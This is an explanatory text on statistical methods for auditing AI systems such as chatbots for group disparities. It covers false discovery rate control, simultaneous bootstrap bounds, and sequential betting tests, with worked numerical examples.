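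Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.019, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, and the auditor wants to keep the false discovery rate at or below q = 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor reports the first three results as findings. Bonferroni's limit of 0.01 would allow only one. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

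Combining attributes quickly increases the number of groups. Two sexes, six racial categories and five age bands make 60 groups and 1,770 pairs. Checking each attribute separately can miss disparities, because a model could favour Black men and White women over everyone else and still have equal averages by sex and by race. Searching a rich collection of groups for the worst case is also hard. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that this search is computationally equivalent to a difficult machine learning problem, finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance even though no rule may fit the data well.

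*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides bounds on disparity that hold for all groups at once. A group's disparity is its average score minus a target, such as the overall average.

1. Estimate the disparity for every group.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and estimate all the disparities again.
3. Scale each group's change to allow for its size, and record the largest.
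4. Repeat many times and find t*, the value that the largest change exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
5. For each group G, compute the lower limit

ε̂(G) − t* × s(G)/P(G)²,

where ε̂(G) is the estimated disparity, P(G) is the group's share of the data and s(G) is its scaling factor from step 3. With the recommended scaling, the margin for all but the smallest groups is proportional to 1/√P(G), as for an ordinary confidence interval.

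In large samples, all the limits hold at once 95% of the time, so the auditor can look at the results before deciding which groups to discuss. The method accounts for overlap between groups and works for some infinite collections of groups, such as all possible age ranges. The limits are less reliable in small samples. In simulations with a target of 90%, all the limits held in 81.5% to 84% of trials with 100 observations and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600.

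Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate when flagging groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance of fairness. They used data on 6,781 people to test COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with the false discovery rate set at 10%. Their method flagged nearly every group aged under 25, so a comparison by race alone would have missed part of the pattern.

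No correction can make up for a lack of data. With 60 people in a group, even a single test against a known average needs a disparity of at least 0.36 standard deviations to reach 80% power. Ferrara recommends reporting the smallest detectable disparity for each group size and using Bayesian methods for small groups. An auditor who assigns the names can avoid the problem by collecting the same number of replies for every group.

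### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Chatbots change, so auditors may want to keep testing. Suppose an auditor collects replies in equal batches, tests all the data so far after each batch, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If there is no disparity, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five tests and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

Giving the j-th look a level of 0.05/2^j keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 0.05, because these levels add up to at most 0.05. But the tenth look then requires a p-value below about 0.00005, so the auditor may take a long time to detect a real disparity.

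### A test by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that the auditor can check after every observation. The auditor imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the groups differ. If the groups don't differ, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large gain is evidence of a disparity.

1. Choose a score between 0 and 1 and set the starting wealth to K₀ = 1.
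2. Before collecting pair t, choose a bet λ_t between −1 and 1. It may depend on all earlier pairs.
3. Collect one reply from each list, with scores x₀ and x₁.
4. Update the wealth: K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(x₀ − x₁)).
5. Reject equality if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Otherwise return to step 2.

If the expected scores are equal, the multiplier in step 4 averages 1, whatever the bet. An auditor who stops when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has an expected wealth of at most 1. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were above 1/20, the expected wealth would be greater than 1, so that chance is at most 5%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds no matter how often the auditor checks the wealth.

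In the ECE example, let the score be 1 for education projects and 0 for engineering projects. List 0 contains the women's names, and the gambler always bets λ = 0.5. Eight pairs might go as follows:

| Pair | x₀ − x₁ | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1.69 |
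| 8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.53 |

Six more pairs with a difference of 1 would raise the wealth to 28.8, and the auditor would reject. If women's names get education projects two-thirds of the time and men's names one-third of the time, wealth typically grows by about 11% per pair and reaches 20 after roughly 29 pairs.

A fixed positive bet can only detect a difference in one direction. Chugg and colleagues instead start the bet λ at 0 and let an algorithm adjust it based on earlier results. The expected number of pairs needed grows slightly faster than 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the average scores, so halving the gap requires a little over four times as many pairs.

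If the budget runs out first, the auditor can reject at random with probability αK, where K is the final wealth. At the 5% level, a final wealth of 12 would give a 60% chance of rejection. The guarantee still holds, but a company might reasonably object to a verdict that depends on a random number.

To allow a tolerance ε, the gambler splits the money between two games, with multipliers 1 + λ(x₀ − x₁ − ε) and 1 + λ(x₁ − x₀ − ε). The auditor reports a violation if either game multiplies its stake by 2/α, which is 40 when α = 0.05. Chugg and colleagues allow negative values of λ here, but the bets have to be zero or positive, because a negative bet could make money when the gap is well below the tolerance and cause a false alarm.

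In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, the betting test kept the false positive rate below the chosen level and usually rejected the null hypothesis sooner than permutation tests with shrinking significance levels. Repeated permutation tests without a correction had false positive rates above 50% in some cases. The betting test also stays valid when the model or the users change during the audit, as long as the expected scores are equal at every step under the null hypothesis.

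Reusing names can break this condition. Once the gambler has seen several replies to the same name, they may be able to predict the next one even if women's and men's names get the same treatment on average. The auditor can avoid this by using new names for every pair, or by averaging all the replies to a name and betting on the averages.

For embeddings, the score can come from a classifier that the auditor retrains after each batch. The test remains valid because the auditor fixes the classifier before seeing the next batch. Each reply can be used first for testing and later for training, so the auditor doesn't have to divide the data into separate training and test sets.

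*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses betting to monitor whether a language model's behaviour has changed. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the method to many streams of data, such as one per prompt, with a separate gambler for each. The gamblers' average wealth also starts at 1 and can't be expected to grow if no stream has a disparity, so the auditor can reject when it reaches 20. If only one of 50 prompts has a disparity, its gambler's wealth has to reach about 1,000 before the auditor can reject.
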